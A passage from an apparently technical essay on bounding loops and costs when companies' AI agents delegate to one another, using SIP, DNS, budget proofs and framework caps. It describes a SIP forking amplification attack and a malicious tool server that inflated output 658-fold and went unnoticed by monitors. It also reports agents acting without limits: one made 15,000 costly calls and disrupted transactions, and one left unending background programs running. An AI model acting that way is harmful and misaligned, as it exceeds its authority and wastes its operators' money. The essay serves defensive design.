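B can then turn "rebook this traveller's flight" into "approve a fare difference of 140 euros" without losing the count. The software could copy a path record in the same way.

The third step is harder for an agent than for a Lambda function. A function usually handles one event or one batch of events at a time, so it is clear which count belongs to an outgoing message. An agent may work on several tasks at once and remember facts from earlier ones. If A receives separate requests about two delayed passengers and sends B one message about both, that message has two causes.

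Lambda has a similar problem when it processes several queue messages together. It uses the highest count in the batch and drops the whole batch if that count is above 16. This is safe, but it can drop messages that weren't looping. A could use the lowest remaining hop limit among the tasks that contributed to its message. Combining two tasks would then never give either of them extra hops, although a nearly exhausted task could leave a new one with too few. A could avoid that by sending a separate message for each task.

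The count also has to survive each change of channel. Possible places for it include:

| Channel | Where the count could travel | How it could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| A2A request | The metadata field, using an agreed extension | An agent doesn't copy it into its next request |
| Email | The Auto-Submitted field or another header field | The receiving software gives the agent only the message text |
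| Support ticket | A separate field in the ticket | The system creates the ticket from the subject and text alone |
| Message queue | A field stored beside the message content | A program copies only the content to the next queue |
| Phone call | No obvious place | The next agent hears only the words |

A phone call would need a different safeguard, such as a record of recent tasks like the one in Moore's seven-day rule. The agent could also say a reference number aloud, but this would work only if the other agent wrote it down and repeated it later. If a person takes the call and then asks A for help, the loop can move only as fast as that person, who may notice the same question recurring.

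The companies would also need a rule for requests that arrive without a hop limit. SIP's default of 70 doesn't stop a loop in which one relay keeps deleting the limit, but a much lower default can. Suppose B deletes the limit and C treats a missing limit as 2. C can then send A a request with a limit of 1, which A may answer but not delegate, so the loop ends.

A default of 3 would be too high in this example. A could ask B again with a limit of 1, B would ignore and delete the limit, and C would start again at 3. A default of 2 ends any loop with at least two consecutive agents that follow the rule. If only C followed it, the loop would continue.

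This default would severely restrict chains that pass through older agents, because the next agent could delegate only once more. It would also be too low for the traveller's own request, which may reach A without a hop limit. A would need to recognise that this request starts a chain and give it a full allowance. A2A's "user" role doesn't identify travellers, so A would have to check whether the account making the request belongs to a traveller or to another company's agent.

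## Fan-out and the multiplication of cost

Even if agents keep the hop limit each time they rewrite a request, it restricts only the length of a delegation chain, not how many chains one task can split into. If B asks C, a partner airline's agent and a seat-search agent at once, and each of those asks three more agents, every request can be within the hop limit.

### How depth and fan-out combine

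Fan-out is the number of new requests a relay sends out for each one it receives. Suppose an originator sends one request, every relay that receives a request sends b more, and this goes on for H further hops. There is one request at the start, then b, then b², and so on up to b^H at the last hop. For b greater than 1, the total is:

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^H = (b^(H+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

With a fan-out of 3 and five further hops, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 requests. At the illustrative price of 10 cents each, they cost $36.40. A single chain of the same depth has six requests and costs 60 cents.

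| Fan-out | 3 further hops | 5 further hops | 10 further hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 63 | 2,047 |
| 3 | 40 | 364 | 88,573 |
| 5 | 156 | 3,906 | 12,207,031 |

With a fan-out of 3, a hop limit of 10 allows a bill of more than $8,800, though the same limit looked cautious for a single chain because it capped the cost of a loop at about a dollar.

The work also finishes quickly, since the agents at each hop can run at the same time. If a hop takes one minute, all 88,573 requests finish in 11 minutes. A timeout or a person watching a dashboard is unlikely to help much in that time.

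Real agents won't all send the same number of requests, and many will answer without delegating. If each request leads to m new ones on average, the same formula with m in place of b gives the expected total. With an average of 0.8, the expected total never exceeds 5, even without a hop limit. With an average of 1.5, the expected total is about 21 after five further hops and 171 after ten.

A group of agents can be cheap to run in testing, when each request triggers fewer than one further request on average, and become very expensive if something pushes that average above 1. An outage at a popular service might do this if every agent that depends on it starts asking several others for help.

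### The SIP amplification attack

A loop lets a handful of relays produce this kind of growth. The designers of SIP discovered this when developers tested their products together.

SIP proxies have good reasons to fan out, which SIP calls forking. Anna's proxy in Leeds, for instance, rings both her mobile and her account in York. Sparks and colleagues describe how an attacker can abuse forking with four addresses on two proxies, P1 and P2:

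- The addresses a@P1 and b@P1 each forward calls to both a@P2 and b@P2.
- The addresses a@P2 and b@P2 each forward calls to both a@P1 and b@P1.

The attacker needs only ordinary accounts and registration messages to set this up. A single call to a@P1 then becomes two requests to P2, which become four to P1, then eight to P2, until Max-Forwards reaches zero. At the recommended limit of 70, the total is 2^71 − 1 requests, or about 2.4 × 10^21. The two servers would have to process all of them and, near the end, keep track of at least 2^70 unfinished requests at once.

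Developers tried a version of the attack at SIPit, an event for testing whether SIP products work together. They used more than two proxies, all of which capped Max-Forwards at 20. A handful of messages set up the attack, and the proxies then began to bombard each other. The developers let the experiment run for several hours and projected that it would have finished in just under ten days.

With a limit of 70, Sparks and colleagues estimated, one call would have taken 3 trillion years to process. (Doubling ten days 50 times actually gives about 30 trillion, but no operator would notice the difference.)

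A few proxies rebooted during the test and rejoined the attack because they had kept the registrations. Operators may therefore have to act together to stop such an attack, which would be awkward for companies that have no contact with each other.

Loop detection works extremely well against this version. If both proxies compare the fingerprints they left in the Via entries, the first call leads to only 14 more requests:

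1. P1 sends two requests to P2, and P2 sends four back.
2. Two of those four are for a@P1, which has already handled the call, so P1 rejects them. It forwards the two for b@P1 to both of P2's addresses, which makes four more requests.
3. P2 rejects the two that repeat an address on their own path. It forwards the other two to both of P1's addresses, which makes the last four. P1 rejects all of these, because both its addresses are already on each path.

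However, the attacker can get around loop detection by using more addresses. Suppose each of N addresses forwards to all N, including itself. A proxy can reject a request only when the request returns to an address it has already visited, and before that the request can visit the other addresses in any order.

With three addresses, the first forwards a request to all three, and one of those requests is an immediate loop. The other two addresses each forward to all three, which makes six more requests. Two of the six reach an address that is new to their path, and each leads to three more. The total is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 requests.

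The total always exceeds N! (N factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N). A request can visit the remaining addresses in (N − 1)! orders, and each of those paths ends with N requests that the proxies reject. For ten addresses, Sparks and colleagues calculated 9,864,100 forwarded requests, even if every proxy detects loops perfectly. They considered it quite feasible for an attacker to get that many addresses.

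The same calculation applies to ten agents that each ask all the others for help. A complete path record and a strict rule against repeats would still allow almost ten million requests, at a cost of nearly a million dollars. If the agents also stopped after five further hops, they would make 36,100 requests, costing $3,610, so a hop limit and a path record together are not enough to keep the traveller's bill small.

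### Max-Breadth

Sparks and colleagues responded with a second number, Max-Breadth, which each request carries alongside Max-Forwards. It limits how many branches the request can have active at the same time. A proxy that sends a request to several destinations at once must divide the number among them.

Their worked example starts with a Max-Breadth of 4 and a Max-Forwards of 5:

1. The first proxy forwards the request to two others. It gives each copy a Max-Breadth of 2 and a Max-Forwards of 4.
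2. Each of those proxies forwards it to two more, with a Max-Breadth of 1 and a Max-Forwards of 3.
3. Four proxies now hold a copy with a Max-Breadth of 1. Each can forward it to only one destination at a time, so the request never has more than four active branches.

The recommended starting value for Max-Breadth is 60, and proxies should reduce anything higher. Unlike Max-Forwards, Max-Breadth doesn't fall at each hop, so a proxy with only one destination passes on the whole amount. A proxy that can't divide its share among all the destinations may try them in turn or return error 440, "Max-Breadth Exceeded".

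A proxy can also reuse breadth. If it has a Max-Breadth of 4 and eight destinations, it tries four first. When one fails, it tries the fifth, and so on until it has tried all eight.

Max-Breadth doesn't limit the total number of requests, because a request with a Max-Breadth of 1 can still visit every branch of a huge tree, one after another. For agents, the tree of 364 requests would take about six hours instead of six minutes but would still cost $36.40. Sparks and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism only spreads an attack over a longer period, which gives operators a better chance to notice it and step in.

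They considered stronger measures, such as lowering Max-Forwards. This would have reduced the damage exponentially, but they rejected it because of the loss of reach that Lawrence and colleagues had warned about.

They also considered making breadth non-renewable, so that a proxy couldn't reuse a finished branch's share. A request with a starting value of 60 could then create no more than 60 branches in its lifetime, which would have reduced exponential growth to a constant multiple. They rejected this too, because it would have dramatically changed how far requests could reach and, they believed, broken existing systems.

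That objection seems weaker for agents. Many SIP networks were already running when Sparks and colleagues wrote, and a wasted SIP message costs almost nothing. Delegation between companies' agents is newer and a wasted request is expensive, so it makes sense to accept a stricter rule before people build systems that depend on a looser one.

The most radical proposal was to abolish forking. The attack is impossible if a proxy only tells the caller's phone where to try next and the phone sends each new request itself. Sparks and colleagues thought this too large a change for SIP, but agents could use it in some cases. B could reply "ask C to approve the fare difference", and A would contact C directly. A could then count every request in one place. But A would need access to C, and the airline would have to reveal which payments company it uses.

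There is little public evidence on how many SIP products support Max-Breadth. On the mailing list of Kamailio, a free SIP server, Tetram (2015) wrote that few free SIP programs seemed to have adopted the 2008 standard. Another member had written a script that divided breadth among branches. In a demonstration, the network kept working with the script, while Kamailio overwhelmed the member's laptop without it. The script was only a partial implementation of Max-Breadth because it couldn't easily reuse the breadth of failed branches. These are two people's impressions from 2015, and adoption may have improved since.

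### A limit on total work in DNS

The Domain Name System (DNS) has had a rule about total work for much longer. A DNS resolver finds the Internet address for a name. It may have to ask several servers, and each can refer it to others, so one question from a user can lead to many queries.

According to *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987), a resolver designer's first priority is to "bound the amount of work" done for a request. Limiting the packets a resolver sends and the parallel processes it starts should prevent endless loops and chain reactions, even if someone has configured the data incorrectly.

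This is closer to what agents need than a limit on depth or breadth, because it covers everything that one request causes. But it is easier to apply in DNS than among agents, because a DNS resolver usually sends the queries itself and can count them.

Even so, software has often failed to follow the rule. Some resolvers could still get stuck in an infinite chain of referrals 27 years later, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Recursive DNS resolver implementations may follow referrals infinitely* (2014).

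One reason is that the rule is vague. *DNS Work Amplification* (Duan, Xu and Perrig, 2026) points out that the original standards don't specify what counts as work, when a counter may restart, or whether separate limits are safe in combination. Agent developers could easily overlook the last problem. An agent with separate limits of 10 helpers, 10 steps per helper and 10 retries per step can make 1,000 calls without exceeding any of them.

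Xu, Duan and colleagues, in *Demystifying Resolver Work*, measured how much work popular resolvers would do for a single query in the worst case:

| Resolver | Limit on outgoing queries | Exchanges caused by one query |
|---|---|---|
| BIND | 384 | 1,459 |
| Unbound | 128 | 493 |
| PowerDNS | 50 | 80 |

BIND and Unbound did not count retries over a different transport protocol or lookups needed to check digital signatures. For each program, the calculated worst case was exactly four times the stated limit. PowerDNS counted both and stayed closest to its limit. Xu and colleagues found that 30 such queries a second were more than enough to exhaust a resolver.

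A per-request limit also fails if the client keeps making new requests. APNIC's *DNS vulnerability, configuration errors can cause DDoS* (2022) describes clients that react to an error by repeatedly sending the resolver the same query. The resolver treats each repeat as a new request with a full allowance. An agent that retries a failed delegation with a new budget would cause the same problem.

### A budget that agents divide and never renew

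These precedents suggest a work budget for agents. It divides like Max-Breadth and covers all the work for a task, like the DNS rule, but agents can't use the same share twice. It would follow three rules:

1. The originator, or A acting for the originator, attaches a sum of money to the first request.
2. An agent that receives a request may spend part of its allowance on its own work and attach parts of the rest to the requests it sends. The amount it spends and the amounts it attaches must not add up to more than it received.
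3. No agent adds money to an allowance or uses the same money twice.

To prove that total spending can't exceed the starting sum W, let S be the amount all the agents have spent on the task at any given moment, and let R be the total of the allowances they still hold. At the start, S is zero and R is W, so S + R = W.

When an agent spends 10 cents, S rises by 10 cents and R falls by 10 cents. When it delegates, money moves from one allowance to another, and R stays the same. If an allowance gets lost, R falls. No step can raise S + R above W. Since no allowance can be negative, S can never exceed W.

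The proof holds for any shape of delegation. If every request costs at least 10 cents, a $2 budget pays for at most 20 requests, whether they form a chain, a loop or a tree. The budget therefore limits the number of requests without loop detection.

Suppose the traveller allows $2 for the rebooking. A spends 10 cents, keeps 40 cents in reserve and gives B $1.50. B spends 10 cents, keeps 20 cents and gives 40 cents each to C, to the partner airline's agent and to the seat-search agent.

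C spends 10 cents and mistakenly sends the whole task back to A with the remaining 30 cents. A, B and C each spend 10 cents handling it again, and the branch runs out of money. The mistake has cost 40 cents, but the two other branches still have their full allowances and A has its reserve.

The software that copies a hop limit into each new request could also pass on a budget, but it would have to divide the budget among the branches. If B copied its $1.50 into all three requests, it would authorize $4.50 in spending.

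If A stops waiting for B and resends the request with another $1.50, B may be working on both requests. A should treat the first $1.50 as spent unless B confirms that it has stopped and says how much is left.

An agent can return unspent money without invalidating the proof, because the money only moves from one allowance to another. Max-Breadth is different because a proxy gets the breadth back after the branch has done its work.

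A budget that the software renews automatically no longer limits anything. Fortune (2026) describes an executive, Jenkins, whose AI account charged his card $1,000 whenever it ran out of money. He didn't have to approve the charges and noticed them only when he saw the total. It would be better for A to stop and ask the traveller for more money. The traveller could then weigh the extra cost, and the proof would apply to the new total.

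### What could go wrong with a budget

Splitting a budget among agents can leave money where it can't be used. Suppose every agent spends 10 cents and divides the rest of its allowance equally among three others. A budget of $2 becomes three allowances of about 63 cents, then nine of about 18 cents. After those nine agents have done their own work, each has less than 8 cents left and can't pay for another request. The agents have handled 13 requests for $1.30, and the remaining 70 cents is split among the last nine. If one branch needs another 20 cents to find a flight, it fails even though the task as a whole has enough money.

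Refunds and reserves both reduce this problem. An agent could give each branch a small initial allowance, then add more from its own reserve to the most promising one. It could also ask agents one at a time and reuse any allowance they return. These options make the task slower or require more messages, but they don't raise the total allowance.

The cost of an agent's work is also unknown until the work is done. A language model may write many times more text for a difficult question than for an easy one. The safest approach is to set a maximum length for each answer, reserve enough money for the longest possible answer, and release the unused part afterwards, although this leaves money idle for a while. An agent that checks its budget only after each call could overspend by the cost of one call, and 50 agents working in parallel could all do so at once.

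The agent's software also has to track costs itself, because billing data may arrive too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud logs record a call to an AI model within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data a day later. A tree of requests that takes 11 minutes would finish long before then.

Limits set with a cloud provider aren't always strict either. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who found an exposed access key and made more than 60,000 requests overnight. The account also had a $1,400 spending cap, which didn't stop the attacker. The case didn't involve delegation, but it shows why a company should find out whether a "budget" blocks spending or only sends a warning.

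The hardest problem between companies is that each vendor reports its own spending. A can't see inside B, so it can't check B's claim to have used the whole $1.50. B's company may even profit from using as much of every allowance as it can. Both this proof and the one for hop limits assume that agents count correctly.

A contract can protect A without making B's reports more reliable. If A's company agrees to pay no more than $1.50 for the request, B's company has to cover anything above that, so B has a good reason to control what it spends on C. But a fixed maximum doesn't stop B from charging $1.50 for 30 cents of work. To prevent that, A would have to compare prices or measure results, as companies do with any other supplier.

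The contract also does not limit the total amount of work if B adds its own money. B might give C a fresh allowance of $5 because the airline considers the customer important. If C and A did the same, the circle could continue at the companies' expense. Their bills might partly hide it, because A would receive payments from C while paying B.

A budget therefore shouldn't replace the other limits. A complicated business trip might justify a budget of $50, and a loop that costs 10 cents a hop could run for 500 hops before using it up. A path record or a hop limit could stop the loop much earlier.

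### When the transcript grows at each hop

A flat price of 10 cents a hop is often too simple. Vendors usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text typically a little shorter than a word. An agent may pass on the whole conversation so far to give the next agent the background it needs. Each agent then has more to read than the one before.

Suppose every agent adds t tokens to the transcript. The first reads t tokens, the second 2t and the third 3t. After n hops, the agents have read:

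t + 2t + 3t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

For long chains, this is about tn²/2, so doubling the number of hops roughly quadruples the cost. The table assumes that each agent adds 2,000 tokens and that reading a million tokens costs $5. It leaves out the cost of writing.

| Hops | Each agent reads only a new request | Each agent reads the whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 tokens, $0.05 | 30,000 tokens, $0.15 |
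| 10 | 20,000 tokens, $0.10 | 110,000 tokens, $0.55 |
| 20 | 40,000 tokens, $0.20 | 420,000 tokens, $2.10 |
| 70 | 140,000 tokens, $0.70 | 4,970,000 tokens, $24.85 |

A loop that runs to SIP's limit of 70 hops costs about 35 times as much if the transcript grows at each hop as it would if the transcript stayed the same length. Fan-out makes this worse because most of the requests are at the last hop, where the transcript is longest. In the tree of 364 requests, the growing transcript raises the reading cost from $3.64 to $20.05.

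Summaries would keep the transcript short, but Chen, Singh and colleagues found that an agent repeated itself more often when software had summarised its history. A company that uses summaries might therefore spend less on each hop but pay for more hops.

A budget in money accounts for this growth automatically. A $2 budget would stop the loop in the table after 19 hops, whereas a hop limit of 70 would let it continue. A budget that counted only calls would not account for the growth either.

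### What runaway agents have cost

An agent's costs can far exceed what its operator expects, as research and at least one real incident show. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with a malicious tool server. In the worst case, a model's average output for a query rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase was about 65-fold.

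The agents still completed nearly all the tasks. One model succeeded in 96.2 per cent of cases under attack, compared with 98.1 per cent normally. Filters and monitors seldom detected the attack. A company that checked only whether its agent's answers were right would probably not have noticed the extra cost until it received the bill.

The tests involved one agent and one tool server in a simulated setting, so they didn't test circular delegation. They do suggest that a single hop can, in the worst case, cost hundreds of times the usual amount. If A planned for hops of 10 cents and one cost $65, a hop limit of 5 would offer little protection.

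Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultants, describes the real incident. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) summarises the incident in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

A global financial-services company used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. Without any attacker involved, the agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent, which could write directly to billing databases, also disrupted live transactions.

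This wasn't circular delegation either. A single agent was repeating its own work, so a hop limit between agents would never have fallen and a path record would have had nothing to record. But a work budget of $100, checked before each call, could have stopped the agent. The calls averaged about $3.30 each, and the agent made at least 250 a minute, so the budget would have run out after about 30 calls, or roughly seven seconds. Churchill similarly recommends a hard ceiling that stops the agent and alerts a person.

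One case does resemble circular delegation, but the evidence for it is weaker. *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, a Rapidflow Automation newsletter, retells an account by the engineer Teja Kusireddy. Two agents reportedly asked each other questions for 11 days in 2025 and ran up a $47,000 bill before their team checked the dashboard.

If the account is accurate, the agents cost about $180 an hour, far less than the accounting agent, and went unnoticed for much longer. Their team had one dashboard that showed the whole bill. In a circle between A, B and C, three companies would each see only part of the cost, and they might take longer to notice the problem.

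## Limits in agent software and what happens when one is reached

Most agent software already has a limit that would stop a single agent from repeating itself thousands of times. This is usually a local cap, meaning that one program counts its own turns, steps or retries and doesn't pass the count on. A local cap works when the repetition happens inside the program that does the counting, but in the circle between A, B and C it happens between programs.

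### Local caps in three frameworks

Developers usually build an agent with a framework, a library that calls the language model, runs the tools the model asks for, and feeds the results back until the model produces an answer. The main frameworks each cap this cycle in a different way:

| Framework | Setting | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | `recursion_limit` | Rounds of steps in one run | 25 | Raises an error |
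| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Model calls in one run | 10 | Raises an error or returns a prepared answer |
| CrewAI | `max_iter` | Iterations by one agent on one task | 20 or 25 | The agent must give its best answer |

The LangGraph figure comes from *recursion_limit*, a reference page from LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph. The default of 10 for OpenAI's framework comes from Tessl's *core agents*, a copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0. CrewAI's *Agents* gives a default of 20, but its *Customize Agents* gives 25, so a developer who depends on the default should check the installed version.

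These numbers don't measure the same thing. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a LangGraph run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls but stayed under a limit of 50. Another forum member explained that the limit counts rounds, and one round can include many tool calls at once. By that count, the run had used only about 33 to 35.

### Why three caps don't stop the circle

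Suppose A, B and C all use OpenAI's framework with its cap of 10 turns. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call together with any tool calls that follow from it. If C sends back the original task, the circle runs as follows:

1. The traveller's request starts a run at A. On the first turn, A's model asks B to rebook. The request to B is a tool call, so A stays on its first turn while it waits.
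2. B's software starts a run of its own, with its own count. On the first turn, B's model asks C.
3. C's software does the same, and C's model asks A.
4. A's software treats this as a new request and starts a second run. The new run's count starts from the beginning, although the first run is still waiting.

After 100 rounds, the agents have sent each other 300 requests, at a cost of $30 at the illustrative price of 10 cents a hop, and no run has got past its first turn. Lowering the cap to 1 wouldn't stop the requests either. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a cycle in which the software runs the tool calls before it goes on to another turn, so each request would be sent before the cap took effect.

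A local cap limits how many requests one agent can send for each one it receives, but the limit is often high. If nirgi's agent had kept making tool calls at the same rate for LangGraph's default of 25 rounds, it could have made about 40. If each call were a request to another agent that did the same, there would be 1,600 requests at the second hop and 64,000 at the third.

The same cap would stop the circle if one company ran all three agents in a single program. OpenAI's framework lets one agent hand the conversation to another within a run, and both agents' turns count towards the same limit. If each agent took one turn before passing the task on, a cap of 10 would end the circle early in its fourth round.

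### Limits that reach beyond one agent

Some products track delegation depth across agents. In Solace's Agent Mesh, agents exchange messages through a central server called an event broker. According to Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, an agent that delegates a task attaches a number, `callDepth`, that records how deep the delegation has gone. Each agent has a limit for calls to other agents, and the software compares `callDepth` with that limit.

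The depth is kept in a list of labels sent with the message, so it survives when a model rewrites the task. Each agent has its own limit, so the lowest one applies, as with limits on Received lines in email. If A, B and C were all on one mesh with a limit of 5, the circle would end in its second round.

However, the delegating agent writes the depth separately from the signed token that proves who the user is and what the user may do, so a faulty or dishonest agent could write a lower depth. The depth is also carried in the broker's labels, so it could be lost if B contacted C by email or through an ordinary A2A connection.

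Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)* describes a different safeguard for its agent Hermes, a cap of five turns per conversation that the agent's owner can raise to at most 20. Hermes enforces the cap on its own, so it can stop an otherwise endless exchange even if the other agent has no limit.

The cap works well for two agents that keep replying to each other in one conversation. It may not stop the larger circle, because Hermes identifies a conversation by its A2A context identifier. If A were a Hermes agent, its conversations with B and C would have separate counts. C could also open a new conversation on every round, which would keep each count at one.

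Another default in Hermes is probably more effective. An agent that receives a task over A2A can't pass it to another A2A agent until its owner turns on the tools for this, which amounts to a hop limit of one for incoming tasks. CrewAI also leaves delegation off by default. These settings prevent most circular delegation, but they rule out the useful chains that A2A was designed for.

Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention*, a tutorial for a toolkit that checks incoming A2A requests, applies the limits at the receiver. Its example configuration limits each sender to 30 requests a minute, looks for feedback loops within a 60-second window, and ends a conversation after five retries. In the test, one agent repeatedly sends messages such as "Try again harder!" to another.

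Like the rate limits that A2A recommends, this would probably miss a slow circle. If each hop takes a minute, C's requests reach A every three minutes, so no two fall within the same 60-second window.

### A survey of unbounded loops in agent code

A developer may also put a cap in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, by Xinyi Hou and three colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, searched 6,549 public Python projects for loops that could keep running a model, tool or agent with no effective limit. The projects contained 33.4 million lines of code in total, and each used at least one of eight agent frameworks and had at least one star on GitHub.

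The researchers' tool, IAL-Scan, analyses code without running it:

1. It records everything in a project that matters for repetition, including loops, model and tool calls, retries, additions to the conversation history, limits and exits.
2. It adds the connections that frameworks create behind the scenes. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file, and the framework may call it later without any visible loop in the code.
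3. It combines these facts into a graph and looks for groups of steps from which the program can return to where it started.
4. It discards groups that do nothing costly, along with ordinary loops such as one that reads search results page by page.
5. It checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never write it.

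This left 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model then filtered out the weaker ones, leaving 74. Two of the researchers examined each one and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the other six cases the loop was real, but a limit elsewhere in the program or framework bounded it.

| What repeats without a limit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
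| Tool calls | 16 |
| Chats between several agents | 14 |
| Workflow steps | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 |
| Nested runs, delegation or feedback from an evaluator | 5 |

One failure occurred in an example virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes for developers. When the model returned an empty answer, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on retries. Each retry lengthened the conversation, which made the next call more expensive.

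The check on coverage is the most relevant part for delegation. The researchers give the example of an agent with a turn cap inside a larger loop, where an evaluator judges its result and can send it back. Each attempt stays within the cap, but the number of attempts has no limit. The three caps on A, B and C fail for the same reason.

It is less clear how much the coverage check improved the results. Without it, the tool found 60 of the 68 failures and raised 10 false alarms instead of 6. But the complete tool found 68, 64 and 60 failures in three runs because the language model's filtering varied, so the difference could be due to chance. The example of the evaluator is a convincing reason to check coverage even without this comparison.

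The 47 affected projects are about 0.7 per cent of the total, but this isn't an estimate of how common the fault is. The researchers looked for missed failures in 239 other places flagged by a coding agent or a language model, and found seven more. They searched only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so the number of missed failures in the other 6,285 is unknown.

"Confirmed" also means that the researchers judged the code capable of looping, but they didn't observe the 68 loops in operation. The loops might rarely occur in practice, since a model might nearly always give a usable answer on its first attempt. The study also couldn't find loops that pass through several companies' software, because it analysed each project separately. A, B and C could each pass the test and still delegate to one another in an endless circle.

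The researchers advise framework developers to provide default budgets and pass them along the whole path that can repeat. Hop limits and divided work budgets follow the same principle, which is applied here within one framework.

### Loops between running agents

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes experiments with agents that had email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. The researchers became interested in loops by accident, when two of the agents, Ash and Flux, seemed unable to stop answering each other. Their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

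The researchers then tried to create a real loop in four ways:

- They asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, decided that the files were stable, and stopped.
- They asked Ash to watch a file that it also had to update. Ash wrote two background programs to do this, neither of which had any condition for stopping, and reported that the setup was complete.
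- They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't step in. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
- They told both agents to answer each message from the other with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days.

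The nine-day loop between Ash and Flux used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost about 30 cents at the $5 per million tokens assumed for reading a growing transcript. The two agents in Kusireddy's account reportedly cost $47,000 over 11 days, so a loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost. An alarm based only on spending would have taken a very long time to detect the loop between Ash and Flux.

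Their loop would also have been hard to detect by comparing messages, because the agents didn't repeat themselves and went on to design a protocol for coordinating their work. A five-turn limit like the one in Hermes would have ended the exchange almost immediately, whether or not it was useful.

A cap on turns wouldn't have covered everything, though. Ash's background programs could keep running after its turn ended. Flux also scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, and if each check started a new run, the turn count would start over. The software around an agent should therefore also set an end date for anything the agent schedules.

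Asking an agent to stop may not work either. In another of the experiments, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. It could not block incoming messages, which is another reason to enforce limits in the software around the model.

This case is weak evidence for predicting how often circular delegation will occur, because the researchers instructed both agents to keep the nine-day conversation going and only two agents took part. It does show that someone other than the owner can start a loop with one ordinary instruction, and that neither agent will necessarily end it.

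### Who sets the number?

The developer, the company hosting the agent and the client making the request may all want different limits. Products already settle such conflicts in very different ways:

- The host's number can win. rkauf, in *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, reported setting LangGraph's limit to 100. The program followed it on the developer's own machine but still stopped at 25 on LangChain's hosted service. This looks like a configuration problem and not a deliberate policy.
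- The client's number can win. Bernstein, an agent scheduler that shares its name with qmail's author, normally calculates a turn limit from the difficulty of the task. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* lets a client replace this with an exact number.
- The software can refuse a low number. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* rejects any limit below 25 and uses another setting or the default, because a lower limit would break runs that are otherwise valid.

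These are all local caps, so overriding one can't reset a count for other companies. When a hop limit travels with a request, a relay can safely lower it but not raise it. Some SIP proxies, for example, reduced any Max-Forwards value above 20, which never gives a request more hops. If a relay receives the number h and has its own maximum M, it can take the smaller of the two, subtract one and send on the result. The number still falls at every hop, so the termination proof still holds.

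A minimum would have the opposite effect. If B raised every limit below 25 to 25, it would reset the count on each round, and the circle would never end. A sensible rule would let relays lower the limit but not raise it. If the task needs more hops, A can ask the traveller to authorise a new attempt.

A relay that allows fewer hops than the client requested can either reduce the limit or reject the request. Reducing it lets short chains succeed, but if A sent a limit of 10 and B cut it to 3 without telling A, A wouldn't know why the task failed at a fourth company. B could avoid this by reporting the reduced limit to A as soon as it accepts the task.

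The companies would still have to choose a common maximum. One proposal for OAuth, a standard for giving one program permission to use another, would allow up to five hops, which is close to the limit that seemed reasonable for the travel example.

### What a vendor gains by ignoring the limit

A vendor that charges for each request might earn more if a circle continued. Whether it does depends on what it pays the next agent. Suppose A and C each charge 10 cents for a request, B charges 30 cents, and every company spends 6 cents on its own model. One round of the circle then has these effects:

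| Company | Receives | Pays the next agent | Spends on its model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cents | 30 cents | 6 cents | Loses 26 cents |
| B | 30 cents | 10 cents | 6 cents | Gains 14 cents |
| C | 10 cents | 10 cents | 6 cents | Loses 6 cents |

Together the companies lose 18 cents, the cost of three pointless model runs. Only B profits, so the others should worry about B. If all three charged the same price, nobody would profit from the circle, and each would have a reason to stop it.

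B gains little by merely failing to lower the limit. If A starts with 5 and everyone follows the rules, the circle ends after five hops and B handles two requests. If B passes the number on unchanged and ignores its own limit, A and C still lower the number, so the circle ends after eight hops. B then handles three requests, and the extra one earns it 14 cents.

Resetting the limit is far more profitable, because the circle then continues until something else stops it. It is also easier to prove. Suppose B writes 5 into every request it sends. On the first round, A sends 5 and gets the request back with 4, which isn't obviously wrong. On the second, A sends 3 and gets it back with 4. If A can recognise the task, it can detect that another agent raised the number.

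A still wouldn't know whether B or C was responsible. Each company could keep a signed record of the numbers it received and sent, to produce in a dispute. The contract could also exempt A from paying for any request that exceeded its limit. B would then lose money on each extra round, because it would still have to pay C and run its own model.

Deliberate abuse may turn out to be rarer than neglect, because supporting a hop limit takes a vendor some work and mostly benefits other companies. Email server operators had a stronger reason to count Received lines, since a looping message fills their own disks and queues. An agent vendor might similarly adopt a limit to protect itself if clients stopped paying for loops.

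### Reporting that a task has run out

When a router drops a packet whose hop limit has run out, the sender can usually send it again without harm, but a delegated task may already have changed something by the time it stops. Suppose agent B reserves a seat before it asks C to approve the fare difference. C asks A about the voucher, and A needs to ask D, but the hop limit has run out, so the traveller is left with an unpaid reservation.

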